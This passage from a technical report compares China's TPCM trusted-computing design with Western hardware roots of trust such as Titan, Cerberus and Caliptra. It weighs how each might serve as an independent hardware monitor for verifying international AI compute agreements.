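1. The requestor and the controller each store measurements of their own software in a security chip, and specify which of the other's measurements they want checked.
2. They authenticate each other with the manager's help and agree on a secret key. The master key never travels over the network, where someone might intercept it.
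3. The manager validates both machines' certificates and checks both sets of measurements.
4. Each machine uses the results to decide whether to accept the connection.

The patent's preferred version uses a TPM in both machines, so the scheme does not depend on a TPCM. Xia Pan (2021), of the trusted computing company Beijing Huatech, later adapted the idea in *Design and Implementation of Trusted Network Connection Based on Trusted Root of TPCM*. In Xia's version, the TPCM measures the system as it runs and signs a report of the results. The two sides use this report to verify each other, which is a form of remote attestation.

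In an agreement between rival states, a shared inspectorate could act as the manager, but both states would have to trust it completely because the patent's scheme includes no check on the manager. The requestor and the controller each contain a component that collects measurements of their software, but the manager has none.

The third party does not have to be neutral either. Under the alliance's specification, the trusted management centre decides whether a machine may connect and also sets that machine's policies and baselines. If a company runs the centre for its own servers, the third party is part of that company.

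In the cloud proposal, Shen and colleagues give the role to a more independent body, possibly a government supervision department. But a foreign government would probably not see a Chinese department as neutral.

### Who holds which power?

The TPCM acts automatically, but the trusted management centre controls what it accepts. Whoever runs the centre can approve a program by adding its hash to the baselines, and the TPCM will then let it run. The alliance's specification does not require any particular party to run the centre. A company would normally run it for its own servers, perhaps with software from an outside supplier, as in openEuler's version.

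Someone may also be able to disable the module. *GB/T 40650-2021*, the TPCM standard, defines a disabled state in which the module responds only to queries and the command to re-enable it. An outside party relying on the module would need to know who could disable it and whether the module would report the change.

The right to update the module's own firmware is just as important, since new firmware could change everything else the module does. The alliance's specification requires the protection part to check its firmware at start-up, but does not set out how to replace that firmware or who may approve a new version. The party that maintains the BMC would probably approve and install new versions.

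| Power | What it allows | Who holds it under the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| See | Read the host's firmware, memory and input/output, and receive data from agents | The TPCM and TSB, while the host has no direct access to them in return |
| Judge | Compare measurements with baselines and policies | The TPCM and TSB make the comparison, but the management centre sets the baselines and policies |
| Report | Send results outside the machine | The TPCM sends them to the management centre |
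| Halt | Withhold the processor's power, force a reboot, or stop individual programs | The TPCM acts under the management centre's policy, with an agent's help for some responses |
| Be updated | Change the baselines, the policies or the module's own firmware | The management centre changes baselines and policies; the alliance's specification names nobody for the firmware |

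## How separate is the module in the products that exist?

The Chinese design gives the protection part its own processor, memory and firmware, but manufacturers can put these in several places. openEuler lists cards, chips and IP cores (ready-made blocks of circuitry built into a larger chip) as possible forms of the TPCM. Researchers have also put a TPCM inside the main processor. In general, moving the module closer to the processor makes it cheaper to install but less independent.

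| Form | What it shares with the host | Who can make it | What it needs from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in card | The board's power supply and connections | Possibly a firm unconnected to the server's maker | Agents for data about running software |
| Separate chip on the board | The circuit board | Any capable chip firm, if the board's maker wires it in | The same agents |
| Core inside the BMC chip | The circuit board, while sharing a chip with the management software | The maker of the BMC chip | The same agents |
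| Protected area inside the main processor | The processor chip itself | Anyone for the software, but only the processor's maker for the hardware | A processor that is already running |

### Cards and separate chips

A card is the easiest form for an outsider to supply or inspect, because someone can take it out, examine it and put it back. The owner can take it out too, so a monitor on a card would need seals or some other way to show that it had been removed. Chinese customers already fit security chips on TCM and TPM adapter cards, like those in Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM*. A TPCM card would need more than these passive chips, since it has to reach the firmware and hold back the processor.

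openEuler's version supports one server, the TaiShan 200 model 2280, with one particular BMC card. A company called HTTC supplies the agent that runs inside the host's operating system, and the trusted management centre also comes from a third-party vendor. The parts therefore come from more than one company, but the module still gets its data about running software from a program inside the machine it is checking.

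A separate chip is harder to remove, and it can come from a different company than the processor does. Huang and colleagues base their terminals on such a chip. The x86 circuit from Hollysys and the solid-state drive with a built-in TPCM also come from companies that do not make the host's processor. These examples are probably the best existing evidence that one company could make the monitor and another the computer.

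But a separate chip can still rely on the host for its measurements. The patent application *Singlechip TEE system based on external TPCM* describes a TPCM outside a microcontroller, a small processor with its memory on the same chip. The TPCM instructs an agent in the microcontroller's trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area inside the processor, to measure the code. The TPCM then collects the result and compares it with the expected value. If an attacker broke into the TEE, the agent could return the expected value whatever the code was, and the TPCM would accept it.

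### Huawei's Kunpeng servers

Huawei has published the most detailed description of a TPCM for ordinary servers. Its Kunpeng servers use a processor and a BMC chip that Huawei designed. According to Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture*, the BMC chip has a trusted core for the TPCM's firmware and a service core for everyday management. The trusted core powers on before the service core and the host. A dedicated TCM chip handles the cryptography. Huawei also claims that the module can control the host, for example by stopping processes, disabling processor cores or forcing a reboot, but so far these claims come only from Huawei.

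If the product matches this description, the separation from the host is real, because the trusted core and the main processor are on different chips. The trusted core and the service core share a chip, so the boundary between them is less clear. The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance requires a BMC-based TPCM to have its own core and hardware resources, but a mistake in how the chip divides its memory could still let the management software interfere with the module.

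Although the circuits are separate, the same company, Huawei, designs the main processor, the BMC chip and the module's place within it. According to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, both chips contain a root public key, which the manufacturer writes into the hardware with eFuses (tiny fuses that can be set only once). The chips use this key to check the signature on their firmware. Whoever holds the matching private key, presumably Huawei, can therefore sign new firmware that the chips will accept.

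A Chinese buyer worried about foreign suppliers would see this as an advantage, but a foreign government would see that one company, under Chinese law, could change both the monitor and the computer it monitors. A mistake in Huawei's firmware-checking code would also affect both chips if Huawei used the same code in each.

Huawei had good commercial reasons to build the module this way. Every server needs a BMC, so putting the TPCM there adds no hardware cost, uses no expansion slot and requires no changes to the board. Other companies that build servers on Huawei's boards get the module ready-made. This design could help the TPCM spread through Chinese data centres, but an outside party could not easily replace Huawei's module with its own.

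The same hardware supports the TPM, TCM and TPCM standards, and Huawei's *Importance and Value of Trusted Computing* says the company can configure the technology to suit the customer. In the TPM configuration, the server uses an ordinary chain of trust that begins in the main processor (Huawei calls this "trusted boot"). An inspector therefore could not tell from a Kunpeng server's model alone whether it had an active TPCM.

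Huawei has planned to make its remote attestation software equally flexible. The Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* lists the TCM and TPCM among the modules the project is meant to support. The software can also extract baseline values from a server automatically and update them when the server is upgraded. This saves a company a lot of work, but the baselines can then come from the machine being checked.

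### Changing the module's settings

The open-source BMC project openUBMC shows how much control an administrator can have over a TPCM. openUBMC's *TpcmService* describes an interface that becomes available once someone has plugged a TPCM into the server. An administrator who has logged in to the BMC can use it to:

- turn measurement off, although it is on by default
- choose whether a failed firmware check blocks the start-up or has no effect
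- enter new baseline values, or adopt the current measurements as the baselines
- change the address of the trusted management centre

By default, a failed check does not affect start-up, so a TPCM with these settings would behave like measured boot. The ability to halt the host is supposed to distinguish the Chinese design from the TPM, but it is active only if the administrator turns it on.

The option to adopt current measurements as the baseline is convenient after an update, but it could also hide an intrusion. In the earlier example, an altered bootloader had the measurement b* instead of b. An intruder with an administrator's password could make b* the new baseline, and a correctly working module would then pass the altered bootloader at every later check.

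The interface also shows whether the trusted software has a test or full licence and when that licence expires. An outside party relying on the module would want to know what happens to the checks after that date. This is only openUBMC's implementation, and other products may have stricter settings.

### What have independent evaluators tested?

Huawei says its TPCM solution has an "enhanced-level security certification" at the highest level that Trusted Computing 3.0 defines. Huawei does not say who issued the certificate, when, or what tests were involved, and there seems to be no public report of an independent test of the TPCM. The certification is therefore weak evidence that the module would resist a capable attacker.

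The nearest thing is an evaluation of Huawei's ordinary BMC firmware under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. *Certification Report Huawei Server intelligent Baseboard Management Controller iBMC version 3.03.00.21* (Cater, 2022) reports that a laboratory in the Netherlands tested the firmware on a TaiShan server and found no exploitable vulnerabilities. Huawei sponsored the evaluation, as developers usually do under such schemes. The firmware reached EAL4+ on a scale from EAL1 to EAL7.

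This is useful evidence about the management software, but it covers little of what matters for a monitor:

- The report does not mention a TPCM.
- The root of trust was outside the product under evaluation. The firmware's secure start-up and updates depended on it, but the server supplied it.
- The laboratory spent 40 days on testing, all of it on logical tests, so it did not try to tamper with the chip physically.
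- The firmware withstood an attacker of "enhanced-basic" potential, the second of four grades that run from basic to high. A state trying to defeat a treaty monitor would belong at the top.
- The certificate applies only to that version of the firmware.

A higher grade from the same scheme would help, but evaluators would need to examine the trusted core, its boundary with the service core and the process for replacing its firmware. Huawei also claims EAL4+ or EAL5+ certificates for its start-up firmware, the security module inside its processor and its BMC, but none of these is for the TPCM.

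### A module inside the main processor

Some Chinese researchers want to do without the extra hardware. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TeTPCM*, argue that boards and chips have held back trusted computing because manufacturers must modify their hardware to fit them. They built a TPCM inside the trusted execution environment of a processor from Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. They report that in experiments it performed well and scaled better than a general-purpose trusted computing chip. Good performance is plausible because a server's main processor is far more powerful than a small security chip, but it doesn't show whether the module is independent.

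The protected area keeps some independence because it has its own memory, which the ordinary operating system cannot read or change if the processor works as intended. An intruder who took over the operating system would still have to break into the protected area. This may well be enough protection for a company that mainly fears malicious software.

The loss is greater for anyone who does not trust the processor. A TPCM on a separate chip can keep the processor's power off while it checks the firmware, as in the Hollysys circuit, but a module inside the processor cannot run until the processor has power. The processor's own start-up code then has to set up the protected area correctly. A flaw in the chip could expose both the module and the host, and an inspector could not examine one without the other. Hygon, another Chinese chip maker, uses an intermediate design, with a dedicated security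 processor inside the main chip.

Li and colleagues nevertheless designed TeTPCM to meet the dual-system requirements of Trusted Computing 3.0. If Chinese experts accept that it meets them, the two systems can be two software environments on one chip. A Chinese endorsement of Trusted Computing 3.0 would then not necessarily extend to a physically separate monitor.

### The security record of BMCs

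A BMC is a more promising place for a monitor than the main processor, but BMC software has a poor security record. Huawei's *Security Advisory* (2018) disclosed that a flaw in the login process of some of its BMCs let users with few privileges obtain or change the passwords of more privileged users. Other makers have had similar problems, with several serious cases in 2025 and 2026.

In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency added a flaw in MegaRAC, a widely used BMC product from AMI, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited (CISA (2025)). The flaw let an attacker get past the login. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, the security company that discovered the flaw.

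A case from September 2025 is more worrying for a TPCM because it involved a BMC's own root of trust. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Binarly had found a way around Supermicro's fix for a flaw in its firmware checks. They also found a related flaw that could let an attacker bypass the root of trust and install malicious firmware. A hardware root of trust inside a BMC therefore does not guarantee that the BMC is running approved code.

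In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* described a flaw in Cisco's management controller that let a remote attacker change any user's password, including an administrator's. Three months later, researchers found more than 24,000 servers on the public internet that leaked password hashes, according to SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*. The cause was a weakness in the 2004 version (2.0) of the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), a management protocol.

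The largest set of findings came in August 2026, when Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reported that HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, had disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in products from eight vendors. An attacker could already get into roughly 12% of the BMCs on internal networks without cracking a password, and the new vulnerabilities raised that to about a third. Some of the exposed BMCs managed servers with a million dollars' worth of GPUs, the chips commonly used for AI.

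It is unclear whether Huawei's products are affected. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* names Huawei, but runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists H3C, another Chinese maker, and not Huawei. The researchers' own list is probably more reliable.

Most of these flaws are in the network-facing management software. In Huawei's design, that software runs on the service core, so exploiting a flaw in it would not automatically give an attacker control of the trusted core. But the attacker might gain an administrator's powers. With an interface like openUBMC's, those would be enough to turn off measurement or replace the baselines without breaking into the module.

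The connection between the host and the BMC is another weak point. On many servers, the operating system can send IPMI commands to its own BMC over a local channel without a separate password. Someone with full control of the host can therefore reach the BMC directly, whereas the Chinese design is meant to keep the host out of the protection part. Network World advises administrators to disable the channel where they do not need it.

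The alliance's specification includes IPMI as one way for the host to send hashes to the module and receive the results. The weaknesses researchers found in remote logins may not affect this exchange. But a server that uses IPMI for its start-up checks may have to keep the local channel open, and its maker would then need to restrict the commands the host can send.

BMC software also needs frequent patches. Under an AI agreement, each patch would change code that both sides had inspected and agreed to trust, so they would have to either leave a known flaw in place or inspect the new code. A small module with its own firmware would need fewer patches than one that relied on the whole management system. This is a good argument for a separate chip, or at least for a trusted core that the service core cannot update or configure.

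### Do any of the modules check AI chips?

No TPCM product appears to measure AI accelerators, including Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei says the Kunpeng module covers the BMC, BIOS, main processor, operating system and virtual machines. openUBMC's interface has baseline values for only six items: the BIOS, two bootloaders, the bootloader's settings, the kernel and the initial files the kernel loads. A server could pass all six checks while its accelerators ran altered firmware.

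The TPCM might cover accelerators indirectly. Huawei says it measures driver modules, the software the operating system uses to control other hardware. If these included the accelerator's driver, the TPCM could confirm that the host was using an approved version. It would still not have checked the accelerator's own firmware and memory.

Huawei could probably extend its module to its Ascend accelerators, since it also makes the main processor and the BMC chip. A BMC already monitors the hardware on its board, so it would be a natural place to add the check. There may be no such product simply because the TPCM is meant to protect ordinary servers from intruders.

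A verifier would need more than a reliable measurement of an accelerator's firmware. The same approved training program can produce a small model that an agreement allows or a large one that it forbids, and the program's hash would be the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, a monitor would have to record something about the work itself, such as how long the chips ran or what data passed between them.

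## Is the contrast with the passive Western model accurate?

The Chinese criticism is correct about the TPM itself. The chip waits for commands, relies on the processor being checked to make the first measurement, and cannot stop a bad start-up. Shen and colleagues object to the architecture, so a faster or better-protected TPM wouldn't resolve their objection.

However, they compare a single chip with a whole security system. The TPM's closest Chinese equivalent is the TCM, and the TPCM has Western equivalents. *Looking Forward*, from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, describes a separate "platform root of trust" that authenticates a machine's firmware and can collect measurements from its devices.

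Many Western computers can stop a bad boot even without a separate module. Intel's Boot Guard uses a small program, signed by Intel, to check the first block of the manufacturer's firmware before the processor runs it. According to *Intel® Boot Guard*, a technical guide, the manufacturer supplies the policy and fixes a hash of its own key in the hardware. Boot Guard therefore resolves the complaint that nothing can stop a bad boot, but not the complaint that the checking code runs on the main processor. A Western design needs separate hardware to resolve that one.

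### Google's Titan

Google has used such hardware for years. Its Titan chip is a small, low-power computer that sits between a processor and the flash memory holding that processor's boot firmware. Google's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) dates the earliest designs to 2014, two years before Shen and colleagues published their strategy. A server with a Titan starts like this:

1. Titan holds the main processor in reset while it runs code from its own read-only memory.
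2. It tests its memory and checks the signature on its own firmware.
3. It checks the signature on the host's boot firmware. Until the check succeeds, the host cannot read the flash chip.
4. It releases the host from reset.
5. The host's firmware loads further software, which it can measure and report to Titan.

Steps 1 to 4 closely resemble the Hollysys circuit for a TPCM, which also keeps the processor waiting and controls its access to the flash chip. Step 5 relies on measurements from software on the host, which is also a weakness of the later stages of the Chinese design.

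Titan keeps guarding the firmware after start-up by allowing only correctly signed updates onto the flash chip. It can also respond to physical tampering with an interrupt, a freeze or a full reset, according to the chip-design company Cadence.

Google controls Titan's keys. It signs the chip's firmware with a key that it keeps offline and that no employee can use alone. Each chip generates its own secret during manufacture, in a locked room with four cameras and no people. Google records the matching public key in a database so it can later confirm that a server contains a genuine Titan.

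Google says Titan can protect a BMC or a machine-learning accelerator as well as a main processor. In this respect, Titan is closer to what an AI agreement would need than the known TPCM products are, although it would check only the accelerator's firmware.

### Microsoft's Cerberus and Intel's Platform Firmware Resilience

Microsoft introduced Project Cerberus in late 2017. Microsoft (2018) describes it as a security coprocessor that intercepts the host's attempts to read or write its firmware. It checks the firmware before and during start-up and while the machine runs, and it can block unauthorised changes. Microsoft designed it to work with processors from any maker and to extend to other devices on the board.

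Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* explains that, in the Azure cloud, a manifest lists the authorised firmware versions, and Cerberus sends measurements to a central attestation service, which lets only trusted machines join the fleet and run customers' work. This service plays much the same role as the trusted management centre in the Chinese design.

Each Cerberus chip's identity depends on a certificate authority that Microsoft runs. Other companies can build the design too, and in the guide *Project Cerberus*, the equipment manufacturer supplies the chip's checking code and policy. According to the guide, Boot Guard checks only the host's firmware, while Cerberus also checks the BMC's.

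Intel sells a similar system, Platform Firmware Resilience. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Intel (2021) says the system verifies firmware images before any firmware runs on the platform, filters malicious traffic on the board's shared wiring, and replaces corrupted firmware from a protected copy. Intel published the code so that server makers could inspect and adapt it. Server makers probably control the signing keys in their own products, although Intel does not specify this in its announcement. Intel (2026) still lists the system as its platform root of trust.

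### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Both Titan and Cerberus leave an outsider dependent on one company's account of its chip. Open designs reduce this problem. According to ACM Queue's *Securing the boot process* (2019), Google released specifications and code for a version of Titan, called OpenTitan, in October 2019. Other companies can use it to build a root of trust from a design that anyone can read. Each chip's maker would presumably choose its keys and how it connects to the host. An inspector would still have to confirm that the finished chip matched the published design.

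Caliptra is another open design, but it is a block of circuitry for use inside a larger chip. Its intended hosts include main processors, GPUs and storage drives. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project and decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025).

The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, puts Caliptra among the first controllers to start when the chip gets power. It then has two modes:

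- In "passive mode", Caliptra verifies its own firmware, but the surrounding chip measures the rest and sends Caliptra the results. Caliptra stores and reports them, much as a TPM would.
- In "subsystem mode", Caliptra also authenticates the chip's other firmware and authorises it to run.

The Western industry therefore calls one of its options "passive". The Caliptra specification also acknowledges that the surrounding chip could send Caliptra false measurements, the same weakness that Chinese critics see in the TPM.

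Both the chip's vendor and its owner sign Caliptra's firmware. If the owner's key is fixed in the chip's fuses, Caliptra runs only firmware that carries both signatures. It also reports which owner key is present, so a remote party can check that the key has not been replaced. The vendor and owner are normally a supplier and its customer, but this shows that a root of trust can require two parties to approve an update.

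| Module | When it starts | What it can block | Who controls its keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Before the processor it protects | Firmware without a valid signature, at start-up or as an update | Google |
| Cerberus | Before the host's firmware runs | Unauthorised access to firmware and unauthorised updates | Microsoft in Azure, or the equipment manufacturer elsewhere |
| Platform Firmware Resilience | Before any platform firmware runs | Corrupted firmware and malicious traffic on the board | Probably the server's maker |
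| OpenTitan | Depends on the product | Depends on the product | Presumably the chip's maker |
| Caliptra | Among the first controllers in its chip | In subsystem mode, any firmware it has not authorised | The chip's vendor and its owner |

### Is a separate chip better?

The Chinese doctrine treats separation as an advantage, but CHIPS Alliance argues that a separate chip is easier for someone with physical access to defeat. A reasonably skilled attacker can interfere with the wiring between a root of trust and the flash chip it is supposed to check. This is much harder when both ends of the connection are on the same piece of silicon.

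The argument is especially relevant to an AI agreement, because the inspected government would have physical access to its data centres and everything in them. Another country could more easily supply or examine a module on a separate chip, but the host country could also more easily tamper with the module's connections. Caliptra's threat model still excludes attackers who open the chip's package, as a state laboratory could.

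Google's *Titanium hardware security architecture* uses both approaches, combining Caliptra inside individual chips with Titan on the board. An attacker has to defeat protections in different places, although Google chooses and operates both protections.

### American guidelines on firmware

US government guidance has also moved beyond recording and reporting. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-193, recommends ways to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any changes that get through, and recover from them quickly and securely.

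According to a summary by the firmware company AMI, detection should happen before the device executes the altered code. AMI also explains how the guidelines grade platforms. A "protected" platform can resist changes but may be unable to repair them fully. A "recoverable" one can detect corruption and restore its firmware, and a "resilient" one meets all the guidelines.

A security module that halts the machine when it finds corrupted firmware lets an attacker put a server out of action by corrupting its firmware. If the module can restore a good copy instead, the attack causes only a delay. But the ability to restore firmware gives the module more power than the ability to halt, because the module can replace the host's code, and whoever supplies the "good" copy can decide what the machine runs.

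The guidelines are advice for manufacturers and buyers, so an American company can ignore them unless a customer or regulator requires them. China's recommended standards are similar in this respect. The guidelines have still influenced products. Microsoft says Cerberus complies with them, and the Open Compute Project's *OCP Security announces version 1.0 specs for Root of Trust* presents its specifications as a way for data-centre hardware to meet them.

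The Chinese criticism is more understandable given its date, though it is much less accurate now. When Shen and colleagues wrote in 2016, Titan was a chip for Google's own data centres, and Cerberus, the NIST guidelines and the published code for Intel's system were all still to come. A Chinese buyer looking for a hardware root of trust might well have found little besides a TPM.

### Checking a running machine from a separate card

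Titan and its relatives mainly protect firmware, whereas the Chinese design also checks the operating system and applications while they run. American researchers also tried part of this. In *Copilot*, Petroni, Fraser and colleagues (2004) put a small computer on a card inside a Linux server to look for rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The US defence research agency DARPA helped fund the work.

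The card read the server's memory without going through the operating system. It calculated hashes of the kernel's code, any code the kernel had loaded later, and the table of addresses that programs use to request the kernel's services. Rootkits often change that table so that requests go to their own code. Every 30 seconds the card compared the hashes with known good values.

Copilot also had to make sense of raw memory, which is an obstacle for a TPCM that works without an agent. Linux refers to memory by virtual addresses, while the card could use only physical ones. For much of the kernel, the difference between the two was a constant:

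physical address = virtual address − 0xc0000000

The remaining kernel code had no fixed offset, so the card read the kernel's address tables to work out each location. This required detailed knowledge of the operating system but no extra software on the server.

A cable connected the card directly to an administrator's laptop, so an intruder who controlled the server could not intercept the card's reports. The laptop could also regularly check that the card was still working. An inspector would want both features under an AI agreement.

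Petroni and colleagues tested Copilot against 12 publicly available rootkits, and it detected each one within 30 seconds of installation. They also measured how much the checks slowed a web server.

| Time between checks | Loss of web-server throughput |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84% |
| 15 seconds | 1.59% |
| 5 seconds | 3.80% |
| None (continuous checking) | 13.52% |

These results show that a separate device can examine a running kernel with little effect on the server's performance, even if the kernel is compromised. They don't show that the device would catch an attacker who had prepared for it, since the tests used ordinary rootkits that weren't designed to evade Copilot. The researchers also assumed the server was clean when the prototype took its baselines, and a person had to decide whether each change was legitimate.

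Outside monitoring also has more general limits. Copilot could read only main memory, and only at intervals, so it could miss changes that were brief or happened elsewhere. Data that changed constantly, such as the list of running programs, was hard to read in a consistent state. Copilot also could not pause the processor, so it could detect a bad program but not guarantee that the program had never run. A TPCM that controlled the processor's power could respond more forcefully, but it would have much the same difficulty observing what the software was doing.

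A monitor can get more information if the host helps. Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018), mostly at HP Labs, modified firmware to send information about its behaviour to an isolated coprocessor. This information was easier to interpret than raw memory would have been, but it made the monitor depend on code running on the host. The Chinese design involves the same trade-off when it uses agents.

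### Management processors and the fear of backdoors

Most Intel and AMD computers already contain a separate processor with more privilege than the operating system. Intel's Management Engine has its own firmware and can work while the main processor is off. AMD's security processor sits inside the main chip and starts before the main cores. Both are therefore well placed to check a machine. *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses Intel's engine to monitor a running computer without taking processor time from the operating system.

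Critics regard these processors as possible backdoors because owners can't fully inspect their firmware or replace it with their own. Nobody has publicly shown that either one contains a deliberate backdoor, but an owner who distrusts the manufacturer has no easy way to rule one out.

Intel describes a newer remote management scheme in which a root of trust in the engine's firmware checks signed vouchers that authorise someone to configure the machine. Nobody has to touch the computer or change its start-up settings, which is convenient for a company with thousands of laptops. But anyone who could misuse the vouchers might gain a great deal of control.

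The TPCM would have similar powers, but its Chinese supporters see them as protection because they expect a Chinese organisation to control them. Hygon's security processor has much the same position as AMD's.

The dispute over Windows 8 and TPM 2.0 also suggests that who controls the module matters more than its position. Chinese critics feared foreign control even though a TPM is passive. A more active foreign chip would surely have alarmed them more, so passivity was probably not their main objection. The module's position still matters because it determines how much harm the controlling party could do.

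### The Trusted Computing Group's side

The Trusted Computing Group can reply that it never meant the TPM to enforce rules on the machine, and there are good reasons to leave enforcement out. A bank and a games company can use the same chip with different policies. A faulty or compromised TPM can give misleading reports or lose keys, but it cannot switch off the computer. A manufacturer that wants enforcement can add secure boot or a module like Titan.

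The group and the Chinese authorities also sometimes cooperated. On 11 May 2016 the group held a summit in Beijing jointly with the trusted computing working group of TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The Trusted Computing Group's *2016 International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit* (2016) lists committee officials on the agenda alongside speakers from Microsoft, Intel, AMD, Huawei and Inspur.

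A speaker from the Chinese chip company NationZ discussed support for Chinese cryptographic algorithms in TPM 2.0, which had by then become an international standard. Another described using TPM 2.0 with NeoKylin, a Chinese operating system. Shen and colleagues placed the TPM in an earlier generation that same year, but other Chinese engineers were evidently still building products around it. The agenda lists no session on the charge that the TPM is passive, and an agenda can't show what the participants agreed on.

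### What is distinctive about the Chinese design?

Western systems have used the same basic mechanism. Titan starts before the processor it protects and can keep it from running, and Copilot examined a running kernel from separate hardware. The Chinese design is unusual in trying to apply one set of policies to firmware, the operating system and applications. But many of its later checks, which go furthest beyond Titan, rely on agents and so are the least independent of the host.

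National standardisation is a clearer difference. NIST's official guidance describes what a platform should be able to do and lets manufacturers divide the work among components. China's standards instead specify a particular module, which gives that module an official status that no American standard seems to give Titan or Cerberus.

The requirement for domestic control is the most distinctive part of the Chinese doctrine. Google and Microsoft also insist on controlling the roots of trust in their data centres, but they do so to protect their own property, whereas the doctrine requires control on behalf of a country. A TPM that supported Chinese algorithms would not meet this requirement if a foreign company still made the chip and controlled its firmware.

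Both countries already have the engineering for a separate monitor, so neither side's negotiators need see it as a foreign idea in an AI agreement. The harder disagreement would be over who controls the keys, where the Chinese doctrine favours the state under inspection.

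## Which proposed AI verification devices have the same shape?

Several proposals for verifying AI agreements use a device that is separate from the chips it checks, much as a TPCM is separate from its host. The closest match is the secure processor proposed for each AI accelerator under flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). The similarity is inferred from how the devices work and doesn't show that either field borrowed from the other.

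### Inside the chip or beside it?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could catch a violation independently. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, network taps in one and sensors for quantities such as power in the other. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A separate device has to infer from outside what a chip is doing, but engineers can fit it to existing machines and the verifier can insist on a supply chain it trusts.

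Security features can slow a chip down or delay its release, which is another reason to keep verification hardware separate from AI hardware. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to give up performance. The experts they interviewed often recommended reserving part of a chip for security alone, which Nvidia doesn't do on its AI chips. The makers of a separate monitor don't have to weigh security against the AI chip's speed or release date, and they can keep the monitor simple.

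Shen's team wanted separation for a different reason, to put the protection out of reach of an intruder on the host. Both arguments favour a dedicated module, though a TPCM with its own operating system is not especially simple.

Imprecision may be the most serious drawback of separate devices. Baker and colleagues think the devices suit agreements under which a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm. This condition becomes harder to meet as developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of AI capability.

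Another problem is that a verifier might need one sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data centre to keep the errors small, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Nvidia alone was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100 chips in 2024. One device per server rack would be much cheaper but less accurate.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a security system to AI chips so that owners can prove claims about how they use the chips. David Dalrymple came up with the idea, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the engineering. Its strongest version has a secure processor, a link to the accelerator, a protective enclosure and rules that the parties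 can update.

The **guarantee processor** collects data about the accelerator's work and checks it against the rules. If the work complies, the processor signs a certificate, which the owner can show to a verifier. The models and training data never have to leave the device. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing blocks in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It could then recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results.

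The processor could go in several places. One is a plug-in card called a Datacenter Secure Control Module, which does much the same job as a BMC, so it is the nearest equivalent to a BMC-based TPCM. The card is easy to replace, already has access to power readings, and might be able to read the accelerator's memory. But it is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card, which handles the traffic between servers.

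An "interlock" is a component on the data path. In the full design, all data and instructions must pass through it to reach the accelerator, so the processor can observe or block them without trusting the accelerator. Observing traffic is useful because a single accelerator in a huge training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and only the pattern of communication shows that thousands of chips are working on one model.

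An interlock in the network card would miss data that accelerators exchange within a server. An interlock closer to the chip would monitor more traffic but would have to work much faster. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators and 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own, respectively.

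Encryption lets the guarantee processors control which accelerators work together:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the accelerators that will receive its data. It finds them in a local table or asks an outside authority, which can refuse.
3. It creates a random session key, encrypts this with the recipients' public keys and sends it to them.
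4. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the data that follows.

An accelerator outside the declared group cannot read the traffic. If an outside authority handles the second step, it also learns the size and layout of each cluster before the work begins.

**The enclosure.** The accelerator's owner has physical access to it, so the device needs protection from the owner. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion as it happens, for example when a fine conductive mesh in its wall breaks, and permanently disables the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest disabling it with a surge from a capacitor or a small charge of reactive material that burns the chip.

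A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking past work, but a promise about future work requires a tamper-responsive one, because otherwise the owner could openly break the seal and carry on. Either kind has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't say how much it would cost per device.

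AI changes quickly, so the parties will want to revise the rules on devices already in use. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. For example, five states might require three signatures for a small change to a limit and four for new firmware. An update can also change who has to sign the next one. In the Chinese design, however, the trusted management centre sets the policies by itself.

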